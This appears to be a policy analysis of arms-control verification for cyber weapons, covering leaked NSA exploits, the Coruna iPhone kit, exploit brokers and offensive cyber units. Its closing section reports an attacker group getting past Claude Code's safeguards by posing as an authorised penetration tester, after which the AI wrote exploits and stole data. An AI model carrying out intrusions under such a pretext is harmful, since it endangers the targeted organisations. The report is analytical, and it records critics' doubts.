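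Itkin and Cohen are sure that APT31 copied EpMe, but they are not sure how it got the files. The group could have captured them during an Equation Group operation against a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring. It could also have broken into the Equation Group's own infrastructure, which would be theft rather than capture during use. APT31 had both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe, and an intrusion into one computer would probably have exposed only one of them.

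### Leak: EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for taking over Windows computers across a network. iVerify (2026), a mobile security company, recounts that the NSA used it for years without reporting the vulnerability to Microsoft. The exploit became public in a series of releases by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Itkin and Cohen give most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
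| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers offer Equation Group tools for auction |
| 8 January 2017 | They publish a list of files, which shows that they have EternalBlue and related exploits |
| 14 February 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly security update |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the vulnerability that EternalBlue uses |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 2017 | The WannaCry worm uses EternalBlue to spread ransomware |
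| About six weeks later | The NotPetya attack uses it again |

Windows users therefore had a month to install the patch before anyone could download EternalBlue, and about two months before WannaCry, but many had not installed it. If a treaty had stopped counting exploits once a patch came out, EternalBlue would have been dropped from the American total before both attacks. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

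The leak also gave the exploit to users with very different aims. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia. Later in 2017, EternalBlue appeared in Retefe, a program that criminals used to attack bank customers.

Investigators can be confident about this reuse because the original is public and anyone can compare it with code from the attacks. They know much less about the leak itself. Itkin and Cohen still called the Shadow Brokers a mystery in 2021, and it is unclear whether the files came from an outside break-in or an insider.

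### Apparent resale: the Coruna iPhone kit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones that passed through at least three users' hands in 2025. An attacker puts the kit on a web page. When somebody opens the page on an iPhone, the kit identifies the model and the version of iOS, the phone's operating system, and then loads the exploits that fit. The researchers saw it in three campaigns, which Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) dates by month:

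1. In February, they captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against carefully selected targets.
2. In July, they found the same software on many hacked Ukrainian websites. The attackers, whom they suspect of being a Russian espionage group, delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area.
3. In December, they found it on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. Criminals operating from China were using it against any vulnerable iPhone, wherever the visitor was.

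The criminals had left a debugging version of the kit on one site, which revealed the names its developers had given to the exploits and to the kit itself, Coruna. The complete kit contained 23 exploits in five chains, for versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

| What the exploits do | Number |
|---|---|
| Take control inside the browser | 5 |
| Get past a check that detects tampering with addresses in memory | 5 |
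| Escape the sandbox that isolates the browser from the rest of the phone | 2 |
| Gain higher privileges in the operating system | 6 |
| Get past a further layer of memory protection | 5 |

A treaty could count Coruna as one kit, five exploit chains or 23 exploits. Most of the exploits let the kit attack more versions of iOS but do not make it more powerful against any one phone. According to the version ranges Google's researchers published, only four of the 23 apply to a phone running iOS 14.4.

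The case for resale is mostly inference. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the Coruna kit spread, but sees signs of an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. It has published no evidence of a sale, a price or a seller. The users could instead have each got the kit from the same supplier, or someone could have stolen it. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the vulnerabilities before Google saw Coruna exploit them, so by then they were no longer zero-days.

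Google's report does not name the kit's developer. The claim of an American origin comes from iVerify, which analysed the criminals' version and says it has "some evidence" that the kit is a leaked US government framework. Its co-founder Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee, said in a webinar that the kit was very likely made by or for the US government. He later called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", Nextgov reports. iVerify points to similarities with earlier tools that others have attributed to the United States, so its assessment is only as reliable as those attributions. The kit also contains comments in native-level English, but English-speaking developers work in many countries.

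In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation, a campaign that spied on the iPhones of Kaspersky employees. The Coruna kit exploits two of the same vulnerabilities. That alone didn't show a shared origin, because details of both were public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that analysts decrypted the kit and found that one exploit was an updated version of Triangulation's. It checks for Apple processors and an iOS version that came out after Apple had fixed the vulnerability. These checks are useless in that exploit, but they make sense if the developers built it from the same source code as the kit's newer exploits. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that Triangulation's and Coruna's kernel exploits, which attack the core of the operating system, have the same author.

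This connects Coruna to Triangulation, but not necessarily to the United States. Jacobs reports in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* that Russian authorities blamed the NSA for Triangulation and that the US government never commented.

More direct evidence comes from two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris, who said that its Trenchant division had developed at least part of Coruna, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check how they knew. A former Trenchant employee has admitted selling other company secrets to a Russian broker, but it remains unclear how this kit leaked, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*. If an insider did take it, Coruna first spread through theft, even if later users bought it.

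Google documented another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword, in March 2026. DarkSword also starts in the browser and then takes control of the operating system's core (Lake, 2026, *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report*). Kits from both families have since spread widely. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, traced them to operators who had not written the kits themselves. The operators bought online advertisements and used more than 480 domains between May and November 2026 to attack iPhone users in over 47 countries.

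*Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) attributes three quarters of iPhone spyware infections to ordinary criminals. Their true share may be smaller, because mass campaigns are easier to detect than a few targeted intrusions.

### What new users can reuse

A copied exploit works only against devices that lack the patch, but the techniques in it can remain useful for longer. Modern phones have several protections that limit what an attacker can do with a vulnerability, and Coruna includes reusable modules for getting around them. One module obtains memory in which an attacker can both write and run code, which iOS tries to prevent. A group that found a new browser vulnerability could combine it with such a module instead of solving that problem again. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have techniques they can adapt to new vulnerabilities,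 although Apple can also block techniques in later versions of iOS.

Coruna's original developers provide the clearest evidence that techniques outlast exploits. They lost vulnerabilities when Kaspersky exposed Operation Triangulation, but they kept most of their method and later wrote two of Coruna's kernel exploits on the same framework. A group can also combine someone else's tool with its own research, as Buckeye did. To use the vulnerability it shared with the Equation Group, Buckeye needed information about the target computer's memory, which it got through the zero-day it had added.

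New users do not need to understand a tool fully to use it. Jian worked even though a message that APT31's developers left in it refers to an "overflow", a different type of flaw from the one Jian exploits.

Payloads are easier to replace than exploits. The criminals' version of Coruna searched photos for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "bank account", and it could load modules for 18 cryptocurrency apps. Google's researchers would not expect this behavior from a surveillance vendor. The payload's log messages were in Chinese and the exploits' comments were in English, which also suggests that someone added a new payload to an existing kit.

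The tools in these cases all attack Windows or iPhones, which have enormous numbers of users, so they are poor evidence that specialised sabotage code would be reused in the same way. A payload written for particular equipment is much less useful to a new owner, as Stuxnet's harmlessness outside Natanz suggests, although the new owner might still learn from how it works.

### Does using a cyber weapon give it away?

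These cases support the claim that each use of a cyber weapon creates some chance that a victim will capture it, which is weaker than the common claim that attackers give a weapon to their victims by using it. According to iVerify, the NSA used EternalBlue for years, and the exploit became public because somebody stole it. No public evidence shows that a victim had captured it first.

Investigators recovered more of Coruna as attackers used it more widely. Google's researchers obtained only parts of one exploit chain when the surveillance company's customer was using it against carefully chosen targets. In Ukraine, they collected three browser exploits before the server went offline. They got the complete kit only when criminals put it on many public websites.

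Developers can also make their tools harder to capture and analyze. Coruna encrypts its later components and stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra protections, or if the user is browsing privately. Jian ran only if its operator supplied a password, though Itkin and Cohen eventually obtained it. Such measures can delay analysis but don't guarantee secrecy.

Case reports cannot show how often capture happens. *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, a 2019 announcement published by Scoop, quotes Symantec as saying it had never before seen a group recover unknown tools used against it and use them against others. That may mean capture is rare, or that groups usually reuse captured tools without anyone noticing. The reports also don't include all the operations in which nobody captured anything, so there is no total from which to calculate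 a rate.

Investigators recognised Buckeye's and APT31's copies because the Shadow Brokers had published the American tools. Before Itkin and Cohen made their comparison, Jian looked like a Chinese zero-day. If a group copied a tool whose original never leaked, investigators would probably credit that group with developing it. Inspectors who tried to check a state's declaration by studying code from attacks could make the same mistake.

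An American declaration also would not have shown that EpMe had been copied, because the NSA still had its exploit. A system such as ExTRUST could have revealed the overlap at any time between 2014 and the patch in 2017 if both sides had entered the vulnerability and described it the same way. The United States might then have learned that a rival could use the same flaw against American computers, but not whether that rival had found it independently or copied it.

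## Exploits bought from brokers and vendors

Two states can also hold the same exploit because both bought it. Governments buy many of their exploits from private sellers, so inspectors who had an accurate count of a state's exploits today would not know how many it could have next month. Public evidence on this trade comes from advertised prices, leaked contracts, court files, sanctions notices and counts of exploits that investigators have found in use.

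### How a sale works

An exploit often starts with an independent researcher or a small specialist firm. Finders who know no government customer usually need a middleman who does, and may not learn who ends up using their work, DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare. Her paper *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025) finds that middlemen with government connections drive up prices and erode trust between buyers and sellers. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), which includes anonymous interviews with brokers and people from hacking companies, describes chains in which one broker sells to another before the exploit reaches its user. In 2012, a broker kept 15 per cent of the $250,000 that a US government contractor paid for an iPhone exploit, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of press reports, leaks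 and court records.

Many buyers want an exploit to themselves. The Russian broker Operation Zero accepts only fully working exploits that have never been sold before, according to Halcyon's *Russian Operation Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits*. But a seller can keep a copy, and the buyer cannot reliably find out whether anyone else has one. Some contracts do not promise exclusivity. In 2013 the spyware maker Hacking Team paid a Russian researcher $45,000 for a non-exclusive exploit for Flash, a browser add-on. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability. In a system such as ExTRUST, two customers who bought the same exploit from one seller would get a match even though neither had discovered the vulnerability.

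Hacking Team paid for that exploit in three monthly instalments of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Instalments can protect the buyer if the software's maker patches the vulnerability soon after the sale. About a fifth of the exploits in the RAND survival sample became public in their first year. Sellers may also promise to adapt the exploit if a patch or an ordinary update breaks it. A counting rule would have to specify whether the adapted version is a new item.

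### Spyware services and hired hackers

A state can also buy a complete service. Roberts and colleagues explain that brokers usually sell a single component, while resellers package spyware with technical support and training. The customer may pay according to how many phones it wants to monitor. The Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, according to its leaked 2016 price list. Another 100 phones cost $800,000. Including installation, the first ten phones cost $115,000 each, and the next hundred cost $8,000 each.

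Other sellers have offered exploits by subscription. In 2011 the American firm Endgame advertised a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, and in 2012 the NSA bought a 12-month subscription from the French company Vupen. A government can also pay a company to do the hacking. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists a $55,000 contract under which i-Soon, a Chinese contractor whose files leaked in 2024, broke into Vietnam's economy ministry.

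Under a limit on exploits, Endgame's customer would have to declare up to 25 a year. The Pegasus customer might have none to declare if the exploits stayed under the vendor's control, and i-Soon's client could have only the stolen documents. Monitored phones would be easier to count, at least for a vendor that already charges by the phone, but a state that wrote its own spyware would have no vendor counting them.

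### What a Trenchant executive sold

Peter Williams, an Australian, was an executive at Trenchant, the L3Harris division that, according to its former employees, had developed part of Coruna. In October 2025 he admitted stealing at least eight exploit components that his employer sold only to the US government and select allies. The thefts ran from April 2022 through August 2025. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how he sold the components to a Russian broker under written contracts, with one payment for the sale and further payments for support.

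On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The same day, the US government sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law against the theft of trade secrets. The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

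Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, and a later article, Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, give the terms of three contracts from the court papers:

| Component | Contract signed | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2022 | About $240,000 | Further payments once the broker had confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
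| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | Not published |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

News reports give Williams's proceeds as either $1.3 million or $4 million. According to the Justice Department, he received $1.3 million under contracts worth up to $4 million. Much of the rest depended on the exploits continuing to work and on him providing support. He received less in total than the price of Item 2 alone, so the broker cannot have paid that contract in full. For Item 8, he had received the first $300,000 when FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, and the last instalment was not due until September.

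Williams also admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. That figure comes from his own estimate, in an FBI interview, of what Items 1 and 3 were worth. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The loss could far exceed the sale price because Trenchant could have sold the same tools to several governments, while Williams was selling copies to one broker.

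Trenchant did not know about the thefts until October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. At some point Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that the Russians had resold it. Operation Zero advertises that it supplies the Russian government, but the published court documents do not show that Russian agencies received these eight components. If they did, a complete Russian declaration would have to include them, and American inspectors might recognise their own country's exploits.

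As with Coruna, the total of eight depends on the unit, because Trenchant sold some products both whole and in parts.

### What brokers offer and what they pay

The highest advertised price for hacking an iPhone has risen sharply since the press first published a price list in 2012:

| Date | Source of the price | Highest offer for an iPhone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Forbes* survey of the market | $250,000 |
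| 2015 | Zerodium, a broker | $500,000, briefly $1 million |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | $7 million |

The first three figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, and Crowdfense's comes from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. Red Hot Cyber attributes the rise to stronger demand and to devices that are harder to hack. The 28-fold increase between the 2012 and Crowdfense rows overstates how much the price of any one product has risen, because the 2012 survey gave a general range for iPhone exploits, while Crowdfense's $7 million is for a full exploit chain that works without any action by the phone's owner.

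Brokers in the same market advertise very different prices. In 2023, Operation Zero offered $20 million, while Crowdfense offered about $3 million and Zerodium $2.5 million. According to SecurityWeek, Zelenyuk said his rivals were probably paying more than the prices on their outdated public lists. He had an interest in making his own offer look less unusual, but Crowdfense published much higher prices the following year.

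An advertised price is a maximum offer, and a broker may publish it partly to attract attention. Actual sale prices can be much lower. Hacking Team bargained one Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 to Azimuth, which later became part of Trenchant, to get into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. But advertised prices are sometimes realistic. Williams's $2 million contract was consistent with an offer that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier.

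According to the compilation, brokers usually pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. Its example compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with an average of about $162,000 for each of Williams's eight components. That comparison is misleading because the average uses only the $1.3 million he had received, and the contracts promised roughly three times as much. The $20 million offer was also for a top-level phone exploit, while nobody has published what Williams's components attacked.

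Price may be a poor common measure of exploits for a treaty, although yield can serve as one for nuclear warheads. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit against Cisco or Fortinet network equipment, so by price 70 of those would equal one iPhone chain. TrendAI considers exploits for such equipment badly underpriced for the access they provide, because attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. TrendAI sells security products and so has a commercial interest, but even if its assessment is wrong, a buyer who wanted to enter company networks would have little use for the iPhone chain at any price.

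A limit on spending would have the same weakness. In 2013 the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for secret purchases of software vulnerabilities. At Crowdfense's maximum prices, that sum would buy either 251 exploits for network equipment or three exploit chains for iPhones.

### Ninety zero-days in a year

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days that attackers have used. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, report 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives the totals for those that Google could attribute:

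| Confirmed or likely user | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Groups seeking money | 9 |
| Not attributed | 48 |

Google attributed 18 zero-days to surveillance vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, the first time vendors had been ahead since it began tracking zero-days. Clement Lecigne, a Google researcher, told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to states, so the two counts largely describe two ways in which governments get exploits. The lead of three is also small beside the 48 zero-days that Google could not attribute.

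Google counts individual vulnerabilities rather than chains, which also affects the comparison. Several of the chains discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities, and vendors often need such chains because they mostly attack phones and browsers. If every vendor chain had used three, the vendors' 18 vulnerabilities would amount to six chains. State groups concentrated on firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, where one vulnerability can be enough to get in. Mobile zero-days rose from nine to 15, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to researchers recovering more complete chains than before. The count can therefore rise without any increase in attacks.

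These figures leave out exploits that have never been used and those whose use nobody noticed, so they do not show how many exploits states hold. Google warns that its total of 14 for edge devices is probably too low because most such equipment cannot run the software that detects intrusions. It also thinks attackers have become better at hiding their use of browser exploits, which would lower the count for browsers. All 90 vulnerabilities now have patches, so the list is closer to a record of the exploits attackers have lost than of those they still have.

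Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. It attributed 12 to Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. Inspectors who treated these counts as stockpiles would conclude that North Korea had disarmed and that China had more than halved its arsenal and then at least doubled it. Detection could also miss many exploits. In March 2016, the private group in the RAND study alone had 79 exploits whose vulnerabilities were still secret, about as many as the zero-days Google found in use worldwide in 2024.

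### Buying after the inspection

Suppose a treaty allows each side 50 exploits. One state truthfully declares none but has a standing arrangement with a broker abroad, so it can buy what it needs over the internet after the inspectors leave. New START had a separate ceiling to prevent a large reserve of empty launchers. A broker's stock of exploits is also a reserve, but it may belong to a private company in a country that never joined the treaty.

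A purchase can be fast. Williams signed the contract to sell Item 8 and sent the code in the same month, June 2025. The published records do not show how many days passed, but he already had the finished code, so nothing technical would have prevented delivery within days. He and the broker had also done business for three years. A first purchase would probably take longer, because the buyer would have to find a seller and decide whether to trust him.

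The right exploit may also not be for sale. DeSombre Bernsen describes "feast-or-famine" contract cycles and warns that a government that loses an exploit is not guaranteed to find a replacement. American agencies tend to buy through large contractors and demand very high reliability and stealth, while Chinese agencies use shorter contracts and a more decentralised system. Uren (2025) notes that DeSombre Bernsen interviewed people from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so her account of American buying is probably better supported than her account of Chinese buying.

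A state that has bought an exploit still needs people who can test it, combine it with a payload and control servers, and reach the target. A Chinese group's use of a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Ivanti released a patch on 11 February 2025, and the group began exploiting the flaw about a month later, in mid-March. The group already had tools built for hiding on these devices. As far as anyone knows, it did not buy this exploit, and it may not have started work on the day of the patch.

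How much these steps slow a buyer down depends on the target. The FBI already had the San Bernardino phone, so the purchase gave it almost everything it needed. A government with spyware already installed could presumably begin monitoring another phone very quickly, because the vendor has done the integration. Cutting the power in a foreign city would take much longer, since the attackers would still have to get through the electricity company's network. Buying exploits would not remove that delay, nor would a limit on exploits lengthen it. A state that had gained access to the network beforehand would already have done much of the work.

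Negotiators could try to limit purchases as well as stocks. Sales leave evidence that developing exploits in-house does not. The FBI agents who confronted Williams, for example, had copies of his contracts and receipts for his cryptocurrency payments. But they also had a warrant to search his home, and an inspector is unlikely to get one for the offices of a foreign intelligence service. The NSA's purchasing budget became public only because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked it. A limit on purchases would also favour states that can write their own exploits over those that have to buy them.

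## Staff, infrastructure and organisation of offensive units

Many states have created military organisations to use the exploits they build or buy. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, counts over 40 that have publicly set up some kind of cyber command. The article summarises his book *No Shortcuts*, which argues that most of these states struggle to make their commands work. According to American University's *Book Review*, the book finds that only seven countries have used cyber operations to disrupt or damage systems: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel.

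### The five components

In Smeets's account, a cyber capability consists of people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and people matter most. Besides developers and operators, a command needs testers, lawyers, linguists, and "targeteers", who propose targets and estimate the damage to bystanders. Some of the work is done in person, as when a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered information about Iran's centrifuges for the Stuxnet operation.

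Smeets argues that exploits get more attention than they deserve. He cites an estimate by the researcher Jason Healey that the US government kept back only dozens of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. Military units can often use known flaws instead, especially in industrial equipment, whose makers take an average of 150 days to produce a patch. When Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, they used a known vulnerability in Siemens protective relays.

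Once an exploit has given the operators a foothold, they need other tools to gain administrator rights, avoid detection, move through the network, and copy or destroy data.

Infrastructure includes the servers and internet addresses that attackers use during an operation and usually abandon if it fails. It also includes what they prepare beforehand, such as cyber ranges (simulated networks for training and testing) and maps of foreign networks. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for example, keeps a database of computers used by network engineers around the world, because those engineers have access to many other systems.

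Organisation determines whether these parts work together. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets explains that some commands may operate only in wartime, so their staff cannot practise on real targets and may leave for more interesting jobs. He contrasts the Dutch cyber command, which had never deployed independently, with Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff and can give them daily missions. However, the American University review notes that such integration blurs the line between military operations and espionage and increases the risk of exposure.

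A state with 50 exploits but none of the other components could break into some computers, but would struggle to cause a particular effect at a particular time. Smeets compares this to the difference between stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street, which takes a hammer, and stealing one from a specific moving car at 2 p.m., which takes planning, surveillance and a team.

Lewis (2024), in *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?*, thinks Smeets underestimates how many states have competent cyber forces. He puts the number at a dozen or more and argues that not using a capability is different from lacking it. He points out that about 30 countries have advanced fighter aircraft, but fewer than ten have used them in combat. The comparison is fair, but outsiders can see the unused aircraft. Negotiators could count over 40 cyber powers if they went by official commands, about a dozen if they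 went by competent forces, or seven if they went by known attackers.

### The Cyber Mission Force

The United States publishes more about its cyber forces than most countries do. The main force under US Cyber Command is the Cyber Mission Force, which has four kinds of team, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026):

- National Mission Teams watch foreign hackers, block their attacks and work to defeat them.
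- Combat Mission Teams carry out operations for military commanders around the world.
- Protection Teams defend military networks.
- Support Teams provide analysis and planning for the National Mission and Combat Mission Teams.

The force reached full operational capacity in 2018 with 133 teams and around 6,200 people, or about 47 per team. In 2022 the government authorised up to 14 more teams, for a maximum of 147. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview gives no newer figure for teams or staff.

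These totals leave out many people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes earlier plans for another 2,740 reservists and National Guard members, who would form 36 extra teams when mobilised. The head of Cyber Command also runs the National Security Agency, whose hackers are not part of the 133 teams.

A fully staffed team may still lack the skills it needs. An article in War on the Rocks attributes nearly all of the force's readiness shortfalls to training. General Joshua Rudd, who now heads the command, told the Senate in April 2026 that the force was meeting readiness standards but was too small for the threats it faced. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) also describes a reform meant to "overmatch quantity with quality". If the reform works, the force could become much more capable without adding teams.

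Counting operations would not solve this problem, because a total alone does not show how many missions were attacks. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports one such total. Rudd's statement mentions more than two dozen missions that year in which American teams searched partner countries' networks for intruders, with those countries' consent.

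### What the i-Soon files show

Much less is known about the private companies that hack for the Chinese government. In February 2024 somebody published over 570 files from one of them, i-Soon, on GitHub. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, written soon after the leak, treated their authenticity as an open question. Germany's domestic intelligence service later treated them as genuine. US prosecutors have since charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, but no court has tested the allegations in the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, and prosecutors may have relied partly on the leaked files.

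Outsiders have not settled on one headcount for i-Soon, even with the company's internal files. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by the German intelligence service BfV, cites a company presentation that describes three "penetration teams", a research team and a support team, with more than 70 people altogether. The security company HarfangLab puts the whole company at roughly 70 employees, while the indictment alleges that i-Soon had over 100 at certain times. The figures may refer to different dates or different groups of staff, and a sales presentation is a less reliable source for staff numbers than a payroll.

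From the chat records, the German analysts found that i-Soon's wages were low and stagnant and that it had trouble hiring qualified people, though they give no salary figures. The company looked for recruits at universities and hacking competitions. According to the indictment, government clients paid i-Soon between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and the company's 2021 revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars.

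i-Soon also sold the tools. In a later part of its analysis, BfV lists 22 products in the main category, at prices from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (roughly €3,500 to €103,000). They included password and email tools, software for hiding where an attack comes from, and a platform automated enough for customers with little technical skill. The analysts had to judge these products largely from manuals and sales material, because the leak contained no source code, as Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* notes.

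i-Soon's record supports Smeets's view that tools alone are not enough. The company boasted of an arsenal of zero-days, but according to the indictment, it relied heavily on deceptive emails. In October 2017 its staff allegedly sent them to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none. The company also gave staff written rules on how to deceive people, such as chatting with a target before sending a malicious link.

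### Offices, laptops and rented servers

Treaty inspectors looking for missiles could ignore buildings too small to hold one. An enrichment hall is hard to mistake for an office because it contains long rows of centrifuges and uranium that inspectors can weigh and sample. A cyber unit needs desks, computers and an internet connection. i-Soon carried out its research and intrusions in Chengdu, a centre of China's cybersecurity industry, where an office full of programmers and security testers would attract little attention.

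i-Soon sold one set of hacking tools installed on a powerful laptop. Another product, for managing large operations, could permanently destroy itself on command. A cyber unit could erase its software and carry its laptops home within the 24 hours that New START allowed for bringing inspectors to a base.

The servers used in an operation need not be on the premises either. A simple operation can run through a single rented machine. A more careful one costs more, but still very little by military standards. Smeets reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

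Cyber ranges are the main exception to this small footprint. Smeets considers them a strong indicator of what a force can do, and contrasts European ranges costing a few million with an American investment of about a billion. Preparation for physical sabotage can leave even clearer evidence. To test Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a copy of part of the Natanz plant, using centrifuges from Libya.

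Inspectors who found such a copy in a military building would have good reason to ask questions. But an ordinary range is dual-use, because defenders also train on simulated networks. Part of it can also run on rented cloud computers. Inspectors could infer from a large range that a state is serious about training, but they couldn't tell how many people it is training to attack.

### Counting people or teams

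If people are the most important component, negotiators could try to count them instead of exploits. A limit on trained staff would be harder to exceed quickly than a limit on programs, because a state can copy a program in seconds but needs much longer to produce an experienced operator. Smeets says some militaries have tried six-week courses, while others have concluded that training takes at least a year.

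Large commands are also hard to hide completely. They recruit openly, and legislatures approve their budgets. The US defence budget request for 2027 includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, of which $4.1 billion is for Cyber Command. A rival can compare such figures from year to year. A government that secretly doubled its force would have to hide the salaries, buildings and training from its own legislature as well as from inspectors.

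The difficulty is deciding whom to count. Attack and defence require many of the same skills, and moving staff between them may take only new orders. i-Soon's internal documents called its illegal intrusions "penetration testing", so an inspector reading its staff list would have found the same job titles as at a legitimate security firm. A count can also be too high: Germany's cyber command looks large, but Smeets says that many of its people essentially do IT work.

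Suppose a treaty allows each side 5,000 offensive staff, and one side has 6,000. It moves 500 to network defence, 300 to an intelligence agency outside the treaty, and 200 to private contractors. The official total is now 5,000, and inspectors who check every desk will find it accurate, but all 6,000 people could still take part in an attack.

Contractors make this kind of evasion easy. The indictment alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and taught police officers to hack without its help. Contractors also have their own subcontractors, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* notes that it is difficult to establish how many such firms exist without more leaks. Hackers may also continue this work after leaving a contractor. Prosecutors allege that one former i-Soon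 employee later tried to break into US Commerce Department accounts.

Reorganisation can also change the total. In June 2026 an American commission convened by two research institutes recommended a separate cyber service with about 20,000 active-duty personnel, up to 5,000 members of the National Guard and 6,000 civilians. The service would be nearly five times the size of the 2018 Cyber Mission Force. Part of the increase would be additional staff, but part would presumably be people who already do cyber work elsewhere in the armed forces.

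Even an honest headcount is a poor guide to skill. Smeets explains that the number of F-35 fighters in an air force gives a rough idea of what it can do, whereas the number of hackers in a cyber force, whether 50 or 500, gives almost none. Operators also forget skills they do not use, so a unit that carried out a difficult attack ten years ago might be unable to repeat it with the same staff. Smeets would rather judge a force by detailed technical reports on its past operations. Those reports are scarce for Western forces, partly because the companies that write them mostly monitor Western customers' networks, which Western forces seldom attack.

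A limit on declared staff or spending could still slow the growth of large military commands. But it would constrain a state with public budgets and uniformed teams far more than one that relies on secret agencies and contractors, so the first state seems unlikely to agree to it.

### AI agents as operators

The case for counting people also depends on the assumption that an operation needs roughly the same number of them from one year to the next. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported an espionage campaign that challenges this assumption. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

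The attackers built a harness that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools, and got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking in.

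Security researchers criticised the report because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that would let others look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore could not check the attribution or the 80 to 90 per cent estimate. Critics also pointed out that the tools were mostly familiar open-source programs, that few of the intrusions had succeeded, and that an AI company benefits from publicity about its model's capabilities. Anthropic corrected an early statement that the AI made thousands of requests per second; the true rate was often several per second.

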